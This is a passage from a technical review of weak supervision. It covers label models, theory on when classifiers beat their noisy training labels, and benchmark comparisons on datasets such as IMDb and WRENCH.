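Most sources are fixed rules or models, so they always give the same vote on the same example. Lang and colleagues therefore argue that the sources' errors are not random flips. A source always mislabels certain examples because of something about those examples, and a flexible classifier given the same features can learn to make the same mistakes.

Suppose again that 20% of the labels are wrong, but that the wrong ones are all the examples with a certain phrase. A classifier that can detect the phrase will get those examples wrong too. With more data it reproduces the error more reliably, and changing the threshold does not correct the ranking of the affected examples. If the classifier cannot isolate the phrase, it treats these examples like similar ones, most of which have correct labels.

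The IMDb experiment shows both outcomes with the same training labels. One classifier uses a *bag of words*, with a separate feature for each word. It can fit the labels perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero, although Lang and colleagues note that regularisation could discourage this. The other is a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, vectors from a pretrained language model that represent a whole text. These figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over training runs for the embeddings:

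| | Rule | Bag of words | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews with a vote | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive reviews with a vote | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative reviews without a vote | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive reviews without a vote | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

The bag-of-words classifier reproduces the rule's votes and classifies all other reviews as negative. Its features are good enough for the task, since it reaches 84.9% accuracy with true labels, but they also let it pick out the two words that the rule uses.

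### Expansion and robustness

Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about when a classifier corrects its labels. They first define the *neighbours* of an example. For a review, these could be its paraphrases. A classifier is *robust* at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbours the same class.

*Expansion* is defined over the examples of one true class that have a merged label. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these examples whose label is wrong. Expansion means that correctly labelled examples have many wrongly labelled neighbours. More precisely, for any classifier the end model could become, let $u$ be the share of correctly labelled examples on which it is both right and robust. If $u$ is more than some minimum $q$, the neighbours of those examples must include more than a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled examples, where $c$ measures the strength of the expansion.

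When a classifier is right on a correctly labelled review and robust there, it gives a paraphrase of that review the same class. This prediction is correct even if the paraphrase has the wrong training label. To match the wrong label, the classifier would have to give the review and its paraphrase different classes.

Write $f$ for the classifier and $\tilde y$ for the merged label, and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the rate at which two labellings disagree. The theorem states that

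$$\mathrm{err}(f,y)\le\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(f\text{ not robust}).$$

In words, the classifier's true error is at most its disagreement with the training labels, plus the label error (reduced more when expansion is greater), plus a penalty for examples where the classifier is not robust. The theorem requires that $\alpha < \tfrac12$, that $q < \tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$, and that the classifier disagrees with the label or is not robust on at most a fraction $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of examples.

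With no expansion and perfect robustness, the limit is the classifier's disagreement with the labels plus the labels' own error. With expansion, the limit can be lower than $\alpha$, in which case the classifier is guaranteed to beat its labels. For a robust classifier, this happens when its disagreement with the labels is less than $1.5\,c\,\alpha$.

Few real classifiers give every paraphrase of a text the same class. Lang and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to classifiers that, for most examples, give the same class to the example and most of its neighbours. The extended theorem also requires that the expansion not depend on a few rare neighbours.

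Feature-blind errors are a special case of this theory. Suppose the sources look at one part of each example and the classifier at another, and the two parts are independent given the class. Blum and Mitchell studied this arrangement in 1998 under the name *co-training*. Lang and colleagues count two examples as neighbours if the part that the classifier sees is identical. Every classifier is then perfectly robust, and $c$ is 1. A tighter version of their theorem gives a true error of at most

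$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)-\alpha}{1-2\alpha},$$

which agrees with the earlier formula for symmetric flips.

### The test on film reviews

To measure expansion on the IMDb reviews, Lang and colleagues had to find incorrectly labelled neighbours for correctly labelled reviews, and vice versa. For example, one negative review calls watching the film "an incredible burden", and the rule labels it as positive. A paraphrasing model rewrites the review without either of the rule's two words. GPT-4 then rewrites the paraphrase to include "horrible", and the rule labels this neighbour correctly.

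They trained the SentenceBERT classifier five times, on different subsets of the reviews with votes. The table gives the classifier's highest disagreement with the labels and its highest true error across the five runs. The limit comes from the tighter version of the theorem.

| True class | Expansion $c$ | Label error | Disagreement with labels | Limit on classifier error | Classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
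| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The classifier corrected more than half of the label error on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where expansion was weaker and the labels were worse, the classifier made slightly more errors than the labels did. The theory correctly distinguishes the two cases.

Averaged over the runs, the classifier did slightly better than the labels on positive reviews, but by less than the standard deviation between runs. (The figures for negative reviews do not quite fit together, since the worst run has an error of 0.04 and the average is 0.045.)

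These limits are not guarantees for the trained classifier, because Lang and colleagues left out the robustness penalty and estimated expansion from only a handful of trained classifiers. Such an estimate can miss the sets that expand least and so overstate $c$. Finding neighbours and calculating expansion also required true labels, or a model trained on them, so a practitioner without labels cannot run this check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the theory to brain images. It calculates an error limit of 0.32 for a model that outlines cell nuclei, about twice the observed error of 0.17. That model also made fewer errors than its training labels.

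A second theorem covers examples on which no source votes. If these examples have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples, and the classifier is mostly robust, the theorem also bounds its error on them. For IMDb reviews without votes, the bounds were 0.37 for negatives and 0.33 for positives, and the errors in the worst runs were 0.16 and 0.29. Lang and colleagues can therefore explain how a classifier learns where all the sources abstain, which is impossible if the votes are sufficient.

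### FlyingSquid's bound revisited

FlyingSquid's theorem does not assume sufficient votes, but Lang and colleagues show that it cannot predict a classifier that beats its labels either. They apply an intermediate, tighter form of the bound to a single rule. The classes are equally common and determined by the features, the rule covers both equally often, and it is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of the examples it covers. Even with perfect parameter estimates, the limit on the classifier's error is at least

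$$4\alpha(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{vote})+P(\text{no vote}).$$

On examples with a vote, the bound on the classifier's error is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is larger than the label error $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha$ is below three quarters. On examples without a vote, the bound is 100%, though random guessing would be right half the time. With 6% coverage and a label error of 18%, close to the IMDb rule's overall figures, the combined bound is 97.5%. The SentenceBERT classifier's actual error was 18.2%.

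Part of this comes from a loose constant, since the core inequality from the previous section allows both terms to be halved. Lang and colleagues also left out the classifier's error on the soft labels, which the full bound adds. Where there is no vote, the soft label is one half, so every classifier has an error of one half. Adding the halved term to this error brings the limit back to 1. Where there is a vote, the classifier's error on the soft labels is at least $\alpha$, so the total still cannot fall below the label error.

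### Which errors the classifier inherits

Lang and colleagues' title refers to *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a more capable model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. Most theory of this covers a single weak model. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider several and ask how to weight them to train a good classifier.

Li and Cai study numerical predictions with squared loss and learning methods that are linear in the labels, such as ridge regression on fixed features. In the simplest case, training filters out the part of each source's error that the end model cannot represent, and the end model inherits the rest. They prove that the end model's error depends only on this inherited part, so even complete knowledge of the sources' errors and the correlations between them is not enough to determine the best weights for the end model.

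Suppose two sources have uncorrelated errors. The first has a mean squared error of 4.25, of which the end model can represent only 0.25. The second has a mean squared error of 1, all of which the end model can represent.

| Weights on the two sources | Error in the merged labels | Error inherited by the end model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 and 0.81 (best for the labels) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 (best for the end model) | 2.76 | 0.20 |

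A label model that overestimated the first source's accuracy could therefore produce worse labels but a better end model. Li and Cai show that weights chosen for label accuracy can make the end model's error above its achievable minimum arbitrarily many times larger than the best weights would.

Unlabelled data are not in general enough to determine the best weights for the sources. Li and Cai construct an example with two sources and two possible targets. The features, the sources' predictions and the trained models are the same for both targets, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 for one target and the reverse for the other. The usual label-model assumption, that the sources' errors are uncorrelated with each other, is not enough to determine the weights. Li and Cai replace it with the assumption that each source's error is uncorrelated with the end models trained on the other sources.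 With at least three sources, this determines everything needed to choose the weights except one number, which can be estimated from a few hand labels.

It is unknown how often this matters in practice, since all the experiments are synthetic and the theory does not cover classifiers trained with log loss or fine-tuned neural networks. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a source's accuracy and its value to the end model was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when the errors were structured.

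How long a classifier trains also affects which errors it inherits. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a small neural network that learns from the labels of a linear one. When data are abundant, the network corrects its teacher's labels early in training. They also observe that training for too long can then make the network worse. Two classifiers trained on the same merged labels can therefore differ simply because one stopped training earlier.

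Teacher errors that depend on a misleading feature are a further risk. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a teacher trained on data in which one group of examples is rare. If the group is equally rare in the data that the teacher labels, the student always improves on the teacher, given enough examples. If the group's share differs between the two datasets, the improvement shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear. The nearest equivalent in weak supervision is a set of rules written from one collection of documents and applied to another. Liu and colleagues improve the failing cases by retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

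### Accuracies that vary by region

A label model can estimate source accuracies using the features, which are otherwise left to the end model. Chen, Fu and colleagues do this in a system called Liger, which drops the assumption of sufficient votes and lets a source's accuracy vary between kinds of example.

Suppose one source is right 95% of the time on half of the examples and 55% on the other half, and a second is right 70% of the time everywhere. Both always vote. A label model with one accuracy per source assigns them 75% and 70%, so it always follows the first source and is right 75% of the time. A model with separate accuracies for each half follows the first source on the first half and the second source on the other, and is right 82.5% of the time. Using one average accuracy per source therefore lowers the label model's accuracy by 7.5 points, even though the averages are correct.

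Liger groups examples into regions by the similarity of their embeddings from a pretrained model, GPT-3 for text or CLIP for video frames, and applies the triplet method separately in each region. It also extends the sources' coverage. When a source abstains on an example, Liger fills in the source's vote on the nearest example if the two examples are close enough.

Chen and colleagues prove that dividing the embedding space into smaller regions reduces bias but increases sampling error. The bias comes from treating a whole region as uniform, and is at most proportional to the region's average diameter and to how quickly the class frequencies, source accuracies and coverage change across the space. The sampling error grows in proportion to the number of regions, because each contains fewer examples. Using a single region is equivalent to FlyingSquid. In their experiments, they used a small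 set of hand labels to choose the number of regions, and the best number was between one and seven.

The next table shows separately what each of Liger's two parts contributes. Every column except the last gives scores for the label model's own predictions. The last column gives scores for a linear classifier on the same embeddings, trained on the ordinary label model's output. Scores are accuracy for Spam and Weather, and F1 for the rest.

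| Task | Ordinary label model | Regional accuracies only | Extended votes only | Liger (both) | Classifier on ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 92.3 |
| Weather | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 17.1 |
| Basketball | 27.9 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 48.9 |
| Commercial | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| Tennis | 82.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |

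Using regional accuracies alone adds 3.8 points on average but lowers the score on two tasks. Extending votes alone adds 13.1 points on average, more than half of which comes from the Basketball task. (The paper's text swaps these two averages.) After votes are extended, regional accuracies add only about one more point. Missing votes were therefore a larger problem on these tasks than accuracies that varied by region.

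*Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Song and Ratner, 2022) presents FABLE, a label model that mixes several sets of source parameters. It uses each example's features, rather than fixed regions, to weight each set. FABLE had the highest average score in a comparison with nine other methods on eleven datasets.

An end model may add less when the label model already uses the features. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on Liger's labels together with the hand-labelled examples, with Liger's prediction as an extra input. Its score differed from Liger's by less than three points on five of the six tasks, and was lower on three. The score improved substantially only on Basketball, from 69.6 to 79.5, but a classifier trained on the hand labels alone scored 79.3 there.

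## Experiments that vary one modelling choice in the label model

In theory, an error in the label model can leave the end model unchanged, ruin it or improve it. Several research groups have measured the effect by training the same kind of end model on votes from the same sources and changing only the label model. The differences range from almost nothing to 83 points of F1.

### Adding dependencies between sources

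Rühling Cachay and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the label model which sources depend on each other. For 25,000 IMDb film reviews, they chose 135 sources, each of which votes when a given word or two-word phrase appears. For Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, they used 85 similar sources to tell professors from teachers in 12,294 texts. They deliberately included overlapping phrases, such as "worth" and "not worth", where the longer phrase should correct the votes of the shorter one.

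The researchers used the true training labels, which a practitioner would not have, to rank the possible dependencies. They then added the strongest ones of each type to the label model, starting with one per type and going up to 40. The end model was a three-layer neural network, and they averaged its test score over 100 runs.

On IMDb, adding the top one or three of each type (5 or 15 dependencies in all) raised the AUC by less than half a point. Adding more made the end model steadily worse. Compared with a label model that ignored dependencies, the worst cases lowered the end model's score by 4 points on one dataset and 8 points on the other. Dependencies that an automatic method inferred from the votes also lowered the score.

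In the 2016 data programming paper, Ratner and colleagues instead found a benefit from letting developers declare dependencies between sources. Bioinformatics researchers at a hackathon wrote 12 sources to tag disease mentions in scientific abstracts, and declaring dependencies between them raised F1 by 2.3 points. (This is separate from the paper's average gain of 2.34 points over hand-ordered scripts.) The 2.3-point gain is a single result from one task, so some of it may be chance.

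The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Twelve sources form only 66 pairs, while 135 form 9,045. The disease task also had 418,000 examples with votes for estimating the extra parameters, and the developers knew why their sources were related. The metrics differ too, and a dependency that corrected only the cut-off between the classes would raise F1 without changing AUC.

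Rühling Cachay and colleagues' ranking may also have selected the wrong pairs. For a "bolstering" pair, the score is the number of examples on which both sources are right, minus the number on which they disagree or are both wrong. Two independent sources with 80% accuracy that both vote on 1,000 examples would score 640 − 320 − 40 = 280, although they have no dependence to model. The score therefore favours accurate sources that often vote on the same examples, such as "best" and "great", which ranked first with 801. This fits Rühling Cachay and colleagues' suggested explanation that their sources were close to independent.

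Dependence is likely to be stronger when one language model supplies all the votes. In 2022, Smith and colleagues rewrote existing rules as questions for a language model, such as whether a comment tells the reader to subscribe to a channel. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2024) put these questions to the language model T0++, merged the answers with FlyingSquid and trained RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, on the resulting labels. They then added dependencies in two ways. One method infers them from the votes, and the other links the questions with the most similar internal representations in T0++.

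| Task and metric | Positives | Sources | No dependencies | Inferred from votes | Inferred from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 49% | 10 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| SMS spam (F1) | 13% | 73 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 93.4 |
| Spouse (F1) | 7% | 11 | 52.1 | 63.9 | 64.6 |

The gain on Spouse, where the task is to find sentences that describe two people as married, is far larger than the standard error of about one point. The gain on SMS could be due to chance, since the baseline has a standard error of 4.1 points. Su and colleagues used labelled validation examples to decide how many dependencies to add, which would have protected against the overfitting that Rühling Cachay and colleagues observed. They also added only simple correlations between pairs of sources, not relations such as one source correcting another.

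### Duplicating the sources

In another experiment, Su and colleagues came close to injecting a known kind of error into the label model. They translated each question into another language and back into English, then added these near-copies to the original sources. The copies provide little new information, but a label model that assumes its sources are independent treats them as new evidence.

Accuracy on YouTube fell from 94.8% to 93.8%, and F1 on SMS fell from 90.0 to 89.0; both drops were within the standard error. On Spouse, F1 fell from 52.1 to 31.0. Removing the most similar questions and modelling the remaining dependencies raised F1 to 58.9.

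The rarity of positives may explain why Spouse suffered so much more. Suppose the label model knows every accuracy exactly and someone adds a perfect copy of each source. The total weight of the votes doubles, which makes the soft labels overconfident. If the classes are equally common, no hard label changes. Otherwise, the weighted sum also includes the log-odds of the class frequencies, which do not double. With 7% positives, one positive vote from a source that is 90% accurate on both classes gives a 0.40 probability that the example is positive. Adding the copy raises this to 0.86 and changes the hard label to positive.

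Copies also distort the accuracy estimates, because a source and its copy almost always agree. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes an extreme case, although it scores only the merged answers and trains no end model. With 13 simulated agents whose errors were independent, Dawid and Skene's model was right on 99.2% of questions and majority vote on 97.8%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the panel included six agents running the same language model, Llama 3.2. The output of Dawid and Skene's model matched the most common answer among those six on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time.

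### Changing how the label model estimates accuracies

For MeTaL, Ratner and colleagues compared label models on three tasks: classifying names in news text, classifying relations between names, and sorting radiology reports by urgency. Each task had 13 sources on average. The end model was always an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. Its accuracy over ten runs was:

| Training labels | Names | Relations | Radiology | Average |
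|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hand-labelled set | 63.7 | 28.4 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 43.9 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Data programming | 78.4 | 49.0 | 75.8 | 67.7 |
| MeTaL | 82.2 | 56.7 | 76.6 | 71.8 |

The label model mattered most for relations, where MeTaL beat majority vote by 12.8 points. On radiology reports the difference was only 2.4 points.

MeTaL uses a different, matrix-based estimation method from data programming, but it also estimates separate accuracies for each class and models related decisions together, such as whether a name belongs to a person and whether that person works in business. The separate accuracies account for the 2.8-point average gain mentioned earlier, and modelling related decisions together added 1.3 points. These gains sum to 4.1 points, which is the whole average difference between MeTaL and data programming. Gains from separate tests need not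 add up exactly, but this suggests that the new estimation method contributed little to accuracy; its clearer advantage was speed.

Fu and colleagues provide similar evidence from four video tasks. They compared FlyingSquid with an older label model that also accounts for the order of the frames but estimates its parameters by gradient descent. The resulting end models differed by at most 2.5 F1 points.

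A poor estimation method can still make the merged labels less accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which annotators with known accuracies cast three, five or seven votes per item. One method weights annotators by how well they agree with the consensus. With three votes, it gave exactly the same results as majority vote, probably because each annotator's own vote makes up a third of the consensus. Dawid and Skene's model recovered 6 to 7 points more of the true labels than majority vote. Its lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, an asymmetry that a single accuracy per source cannot represent. The simulation did not include training a classifier on the merged labels.

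Ratner and colleagues also compared the accuracy of MeTaL's own predictions with that of the end model trained on them:

| Task | Training examples | Label model | End model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 62,547 | 75.2 | 82.2 | 7.0 |
| Relations | 9,090 | 55.3 | 57.4 | 2.1 |
| Radiology | 2,630 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 1.0 |

(The paper gives the end model's accuracy on relations as 57.4 here and 56.7 in the main comparison.) The gain is larger where there are more training examples, but other differences between the three tasks could also explain this. The names task alone provides better evidence, because the end model's accuracy on it rose as Ratner and colleagues added more unlabelled text.

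On that task, an end model trained on majority-vote labels reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for MeTaL's label model. Training on a large dataset therefore more than made up for the simpler merging rule. Training the end model on the label model's labels instead added another 5.3 points.

### Ignoring time, and tasks with rare positives

The largest difference is on the Interview task, in which Fu and colleagues look for interviews with US senator Bernie Sanders in television news. The sources use face recognition and transcripts. Because an interview lasts for many frames, votes on one frame are also evidence about its neighbours. The data programming baseline labels each frame separately, while the sequential model and FlyingSquid use several frames together. The next table gives the end model's F1 on all seven tasks, starting with the one with the fewest positives.

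| Task | Positives | Majority vote | Data programming | Sequential model | FlyingSquid | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 3% | 58.0 | 8.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 83.3 |
| Spouse | 7% | 19.3 | 44.7 | – | 49.6 | 30.3 |
| Basketball | 12% | 8.1 | 7.7 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 30.5 |
| Commercial | 32% | 91.8 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 92.3 | 2.5 |
| Tennis | 34% | 80.2 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 2.6 |
| Spam | 49% | 88.3 | 91.8 | – | 92.3 | 4.0 |
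| Weather | 53% | 87.3 | 87.3 | – | 88.9 | 1.6 |

On Interview, data programming scored 8.7, much worse than majority vote and barely above the 5.8 that a classifier would get by labelling every frame an interview. Estimating accuracies with the wrong structure was therefore more harmful than not estimating them. On Commercial, which also consists of television frames, ignoring time made almost no difference.

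The sequential model also uses votes from neighbouring frames to label each frame, so the 83-point gap includes the benefit of this extra evidence as well as the harm from any errors in the estimated accuracies.

Large losses cluster in the tasks with rare positives. The choice of label model changes F1 by at least 30 points in the three tasks with at most 12% positives, and by at most 4 points in the other four. The results of Su and colleagues follow the same pattern, with the largest effects on Spouse and the smallest on YouTube.

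F1 exaggerates this pattern. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the positives, and its false-alarm rate on negatives rises from 5% to 10%. This same change lowers F1 from 92 to 90 if the classes are equally common, but from 51 to 35 if only 3% of examples are positive, because the additional false alarms then outnumber the true positives.

When positives are rare, even a low false positive rate can also make many of the positive training labels wrong. If 10% of examples are positive and the label model marks 5% of negatives as positive, almost a third of the positive labels are wrong, even if the label model finds every true positive. The end model learns what a positive example looks like from these labels.

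Some of the lost F1 may be easy to recover by adjusting the cut-off, because a wrong class prior or unequal error rates can shift it without harming the ranking. Fu and colleagues report F1 but not AUC, so their results don't show whether the loss comes from a shifted cut-off or a worse ranking.

Large losses can also occur when positives are not rare. IMDb has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, yet in experiments by Rühling Cachay and colleagues, adding too many dependencies lowered AUC by at least 4 points, a loss that changing the cut-off cannot recover. In MeTaL's relations task, the gap between label models was nearly 13 points of accuracy.

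Tuning may also have favoured FlyingSquid. Fu and colleagues took the class prior for their own label model from a labelled development set, or tried several values, and they used the same labels to choose triplets. For the competing label models, they used settings from earlier papers. A wrong prior does the most damage when positives are rare, so tuning it could matter most in the tasks with the largest gaps. MeTaL's developers were also testing their own method, although they used their 200 to 350 labelled examples per task to tune the end model. The result from Rühling Cachay and colleagues is more persuasive in this respect, because it counts against several types of dependency they had proposed themselves.

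### Abstentions and single triplets

In the tests by Fu and colleagues mentioned earlier, replacing abstentions with random votes lowered FlyingSquid's average F1 over the three text tasks by 25.6 points, and using single random triplets lowered it by 23.8. The two losses are not directly comparable, because the first was measured on the end model and the second on the label model.

| What was scored | Spouse | Spam | Weather |
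|---|---|---|---|
| End model, normal FlyingSquid | 49.6 | 92.3 | 88.9 |
| End model, random votes for abstentions | 20.9 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Label model, normal FlyingSquid | 47.0 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Label model, one random triplet (average) | 37.9 | 73.4 | 31.0 |
| Label model, one random triplet (worst to best) | 4.5–51.2 | 67.0–83.6 | 0.0–77.6 |

The abstention test mainly measures lost information. Suppose a source votes on 10% of examples and is right on 90% of those. If random votes replace its abstentions, its accuracy falls to 54% and the correct weight for its votes falls from 2.20 to 0.16. Even a label model that estimates the new accuracy perfectly cannot distinguish the informative votes from the random ones.

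Forcing sources to make a real guess when unsure does less harm. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, compared sources that could abstain with sources that always had to vote. Forced votes lowered the end model's F1 by 8.8 points on YouTube comments, 3.1 on news articles and 2.1 on a finance dataset.

The triplet test measures estimation error more directly, since the votes stay the same. Most of the average loss comes from Weather, where the label model lost 46.6 points, compared with an average of 12.4 on the other two tasks. Estimation is unusually hard on Weather because it has 103 sources that often abstain and only 187 training examples. Its test set is also small, with 50 examples. Many of the Weather triplets give an accuracy estimate of zero, which makes the median over triplets zero for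 many sources, so the mean worked better for Fu and colleagues. This is an exception to the earlier advice to use the median when some sources are dependent.

Fu and colleagues did not train end models on the single-triplet labels, so we can't tell from the test how much of the damage would have remained after training.

### Sources written with newer language models

Most of these experiments used end models that are now old, such as LSTMs, logistic regression and image networks from the 2010s. The sources were mostly handwritten rules. Lam and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, with rules written by GPT-4.1 alongside small classifiers trained on a few hand labels. They kept these sources fixed and swapped five label models. The scores are weighted F1, an average over classes in proportion to their size:

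| Label model | IMDb: labels | IMDb: end model | Finance: labels | Finance: end model | Massive: labels | Massive: end model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.2 | 75.6 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 77.8 | 61.8 |
| Weighted majority vote | 83.2 | 75.7 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 75.2 | 60.2 |
| Dawid and Skene | 82.6 | 74.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 75.1 | 60.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 83.0 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 50.1 | 73.1 | 49.0 |
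| Snorkel | 82.9 | 75.2 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 77.3 | 60.7 |

On IMDb, the choice of label model hardly matters. On Finance, replacing majority vote with another label model can raise the end model's score by 5.8 points or lower it by 6.0. On Massive, a dataset with many classes, no other label model beats majority vote.

FlyingSquid's results do not fit Lam and colleagues' conclusion that better labels lead to proportionate gains in the end model. On Massive, its labels score only 2 points below those from Dawid and Skene's model, but its end model scores almost 12 points lower. On Finance, its labels are better than those of the weighted majority vote, but its end model is worse.

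They attribute FlyingSquid's poor results to its assumption that sources are independent. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dawid and Skene's model makes the same assumption and does well on both datasets. FlyingSquid may often have chosen the right class but given it the wrong probability. F1 for the labels depends only on the most probable class, while an end model trained on soft labels also learns from the probabilities.

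### Errors of a known size

All these comparisons replace one label model with another, which changes the estimated accuracies, the confidence of the labels and often the structure of the model at the same time. Adding an error of a chosen size to the estimated accuracies would isolate the effect of that error.

*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) varies the accuracy of the labels used to test a classifier. It simulates a diagnostic model for a disease that 10% of patients have, and checks it against language-model labels that are 90% to 100% accurate on each class. The label errors distorted the model's estimated sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) much more than its estimated specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). For example, suppose the labels wrongly mark a random 5% of healthy patients as sick and make no other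 mistakes. A model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 98% would then appear to detect only 68% of sick patients. Machine-made labels for a rare class could similarly mislead anyone who uses them to tune a label model or an end model.

The equivalent experiment for training would start from a fitted label model, change one source's estimated accuracy by, say, ten points, and retrain the end model on the new labels. None of the studies above does this. Su and colleagues come closest by duplicating sources, a known cause of error, but how much this changes the estimated accuracies is unknown.

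## Benchmark comparisons across many datasets

The choice of label model can matter a great deal in one experiment and not at all in another. Benchmarks help show which outcome is typical by running several label models on the same datasets. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collects 22 public datasets and the sources that earlier researchers wrote for them. Fourteen are classification tasks, with 4 to 164 sources and 1,586 to 96,000 training examples each. The other eight are sequence-tagging tasks, in which the model labels each word of a sentence, for example as part of a person's name.

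The classification experiments compared majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, data programming, MeTaL, FlyingSquid and a "weighted majority vote" that weights votes by class frequency rather than source accuracy. The classifiers trained on the merged labels were logistic regression, a small neural network and the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. The two language models were also trained with COSINE, which revises the labels during training. Counting hard and soft labels separately gives 83 methods.

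Zhang, Yu and colleagues tuned these methods on labelled validation data, which ranged from 120 to 12,000 examples per classification dataset. For MeTaL, they tried up to 125 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and training length. Majority vote has nothing to tune, so any advantage from tuning would have gone to the label models that estimate accuracies.

### Majority vote has the best average

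The table gives the average score of classifiers trained on soft labels. The scores are accuracy on some datasets and F1 on others.

| Label model | Small neural network (14 datasets) | BERT (10 text datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| Weighted by class frequency | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| MeTaL | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Dawid and Skene | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Data programming | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| FlyingSquid | 57.7 | 51.1 |

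Majority vote also has the highest average with the other four end models. However, on the 13 datasets that have true training labels, the small neural network averages 73.8 when trained on majority-vote labels and 81.1 when trained on true labels.

The scores behind these averages vary widely between datasets. FlyingSquid has the lowest average, but it is part of the best-scoring method on four of the 14 datasets, more than any other label model, compared with one for majority vote. With 83 methods to choose from, some of these wins are probably luck. FlyingSquid was designed for two classes, and WRENCH extends it by treating each class in turn as positive and the rest as negative. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions into six types, the neural network scores 25.6 with FlyingSquid and 63.9 with majority vote.

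Most of data programming's deficit comes from one dataset, SMS spam, where the neural network scores 27.2 when trained on its labels and 91.9 when trained on majority-vote labels. Without SMS, data programming's gap to majority vote falls from 6.9 points to 2.5, and it overtakes Dawid and Skene's model. The SMS rules conflict on fewer than 1% of messages, so a label model that rates them as accurate should give nearly the same hard labels as majority vote. Yet data programming does just as badly on SMS with hard labels, scoring 26.2. It probably either estimated that some rules were worse than chance or used a wrong class prior that outweighed their votes.

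The newer label models do better when the sources are chosen to be difficult. Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated keyword rules for Yelp reviews and YouTube comments, using the true labels to control the rules' properties. With the most accurate rules, all the label models produced merged labels of similar quality. With strongly correlated rules, or rules whose accuracy varied between groups of similar texts, data programming, MeTaL and FlyingSquid produced clearly better labels than the others. This is surprising for the correlated rules, since these models usually assume independence. The researchers scored only the merged labels, so their results don't show whether classifiers trained on those labels would also be better.

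### A contrary result

In one comparison, weighted votes produced a much more accurate classifier than majority vote. Gao and Goswami (2021), in *The Word is Mightier than the Label*, used automatically chosen keywords to label IMDb reviews and newsgroup posts. They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the labels that passed a confidence threshold. When data programming weighted the votes, the classifier was 76.8% accurate on IMDb and 80.1% accurate on four newsgroup topics. With majority vote, it was 50.0% and 27.1% accurate, which is close to chance.

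Something other than equal weighting probably caused the majority-vote baseline to fail on IMDb. Gao and Goswami report an AUC of 0.166 for it, which means that it usually ranks negative reviews above positive ones. Reversing that ranking would give 0.834, close to the 0.850 for data programming, so the two classes may have been swapped somewhere. The paper also reports that the same classifier can find half of the positives with a false-positive rate of 7.5%, which is inconsistent with the reported AUC because any classifier that does this has an AUC of at least 0.46. I would need a corrected baseline before treating this result as evidence against majority vote.

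### Do better labels train better classifiers?

The WRENCH results can also be used to compare label quality with classifier quality. For each classification dataset, one can rank majority vote, weighted majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model and data programming first by the score of their merged labels and then by the score of the neural network trained on those labels. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The same calculation works for the tagging datasets, where Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared eight label models and always trained on hard labels.

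| Datasets | Training labels | End model | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 classification | Soft | Small neural network | 0.21 |
| 14 classification | Hard | Small neural network | 0.60 |
| 8 tagging | Hard | BERT | 0.72 |

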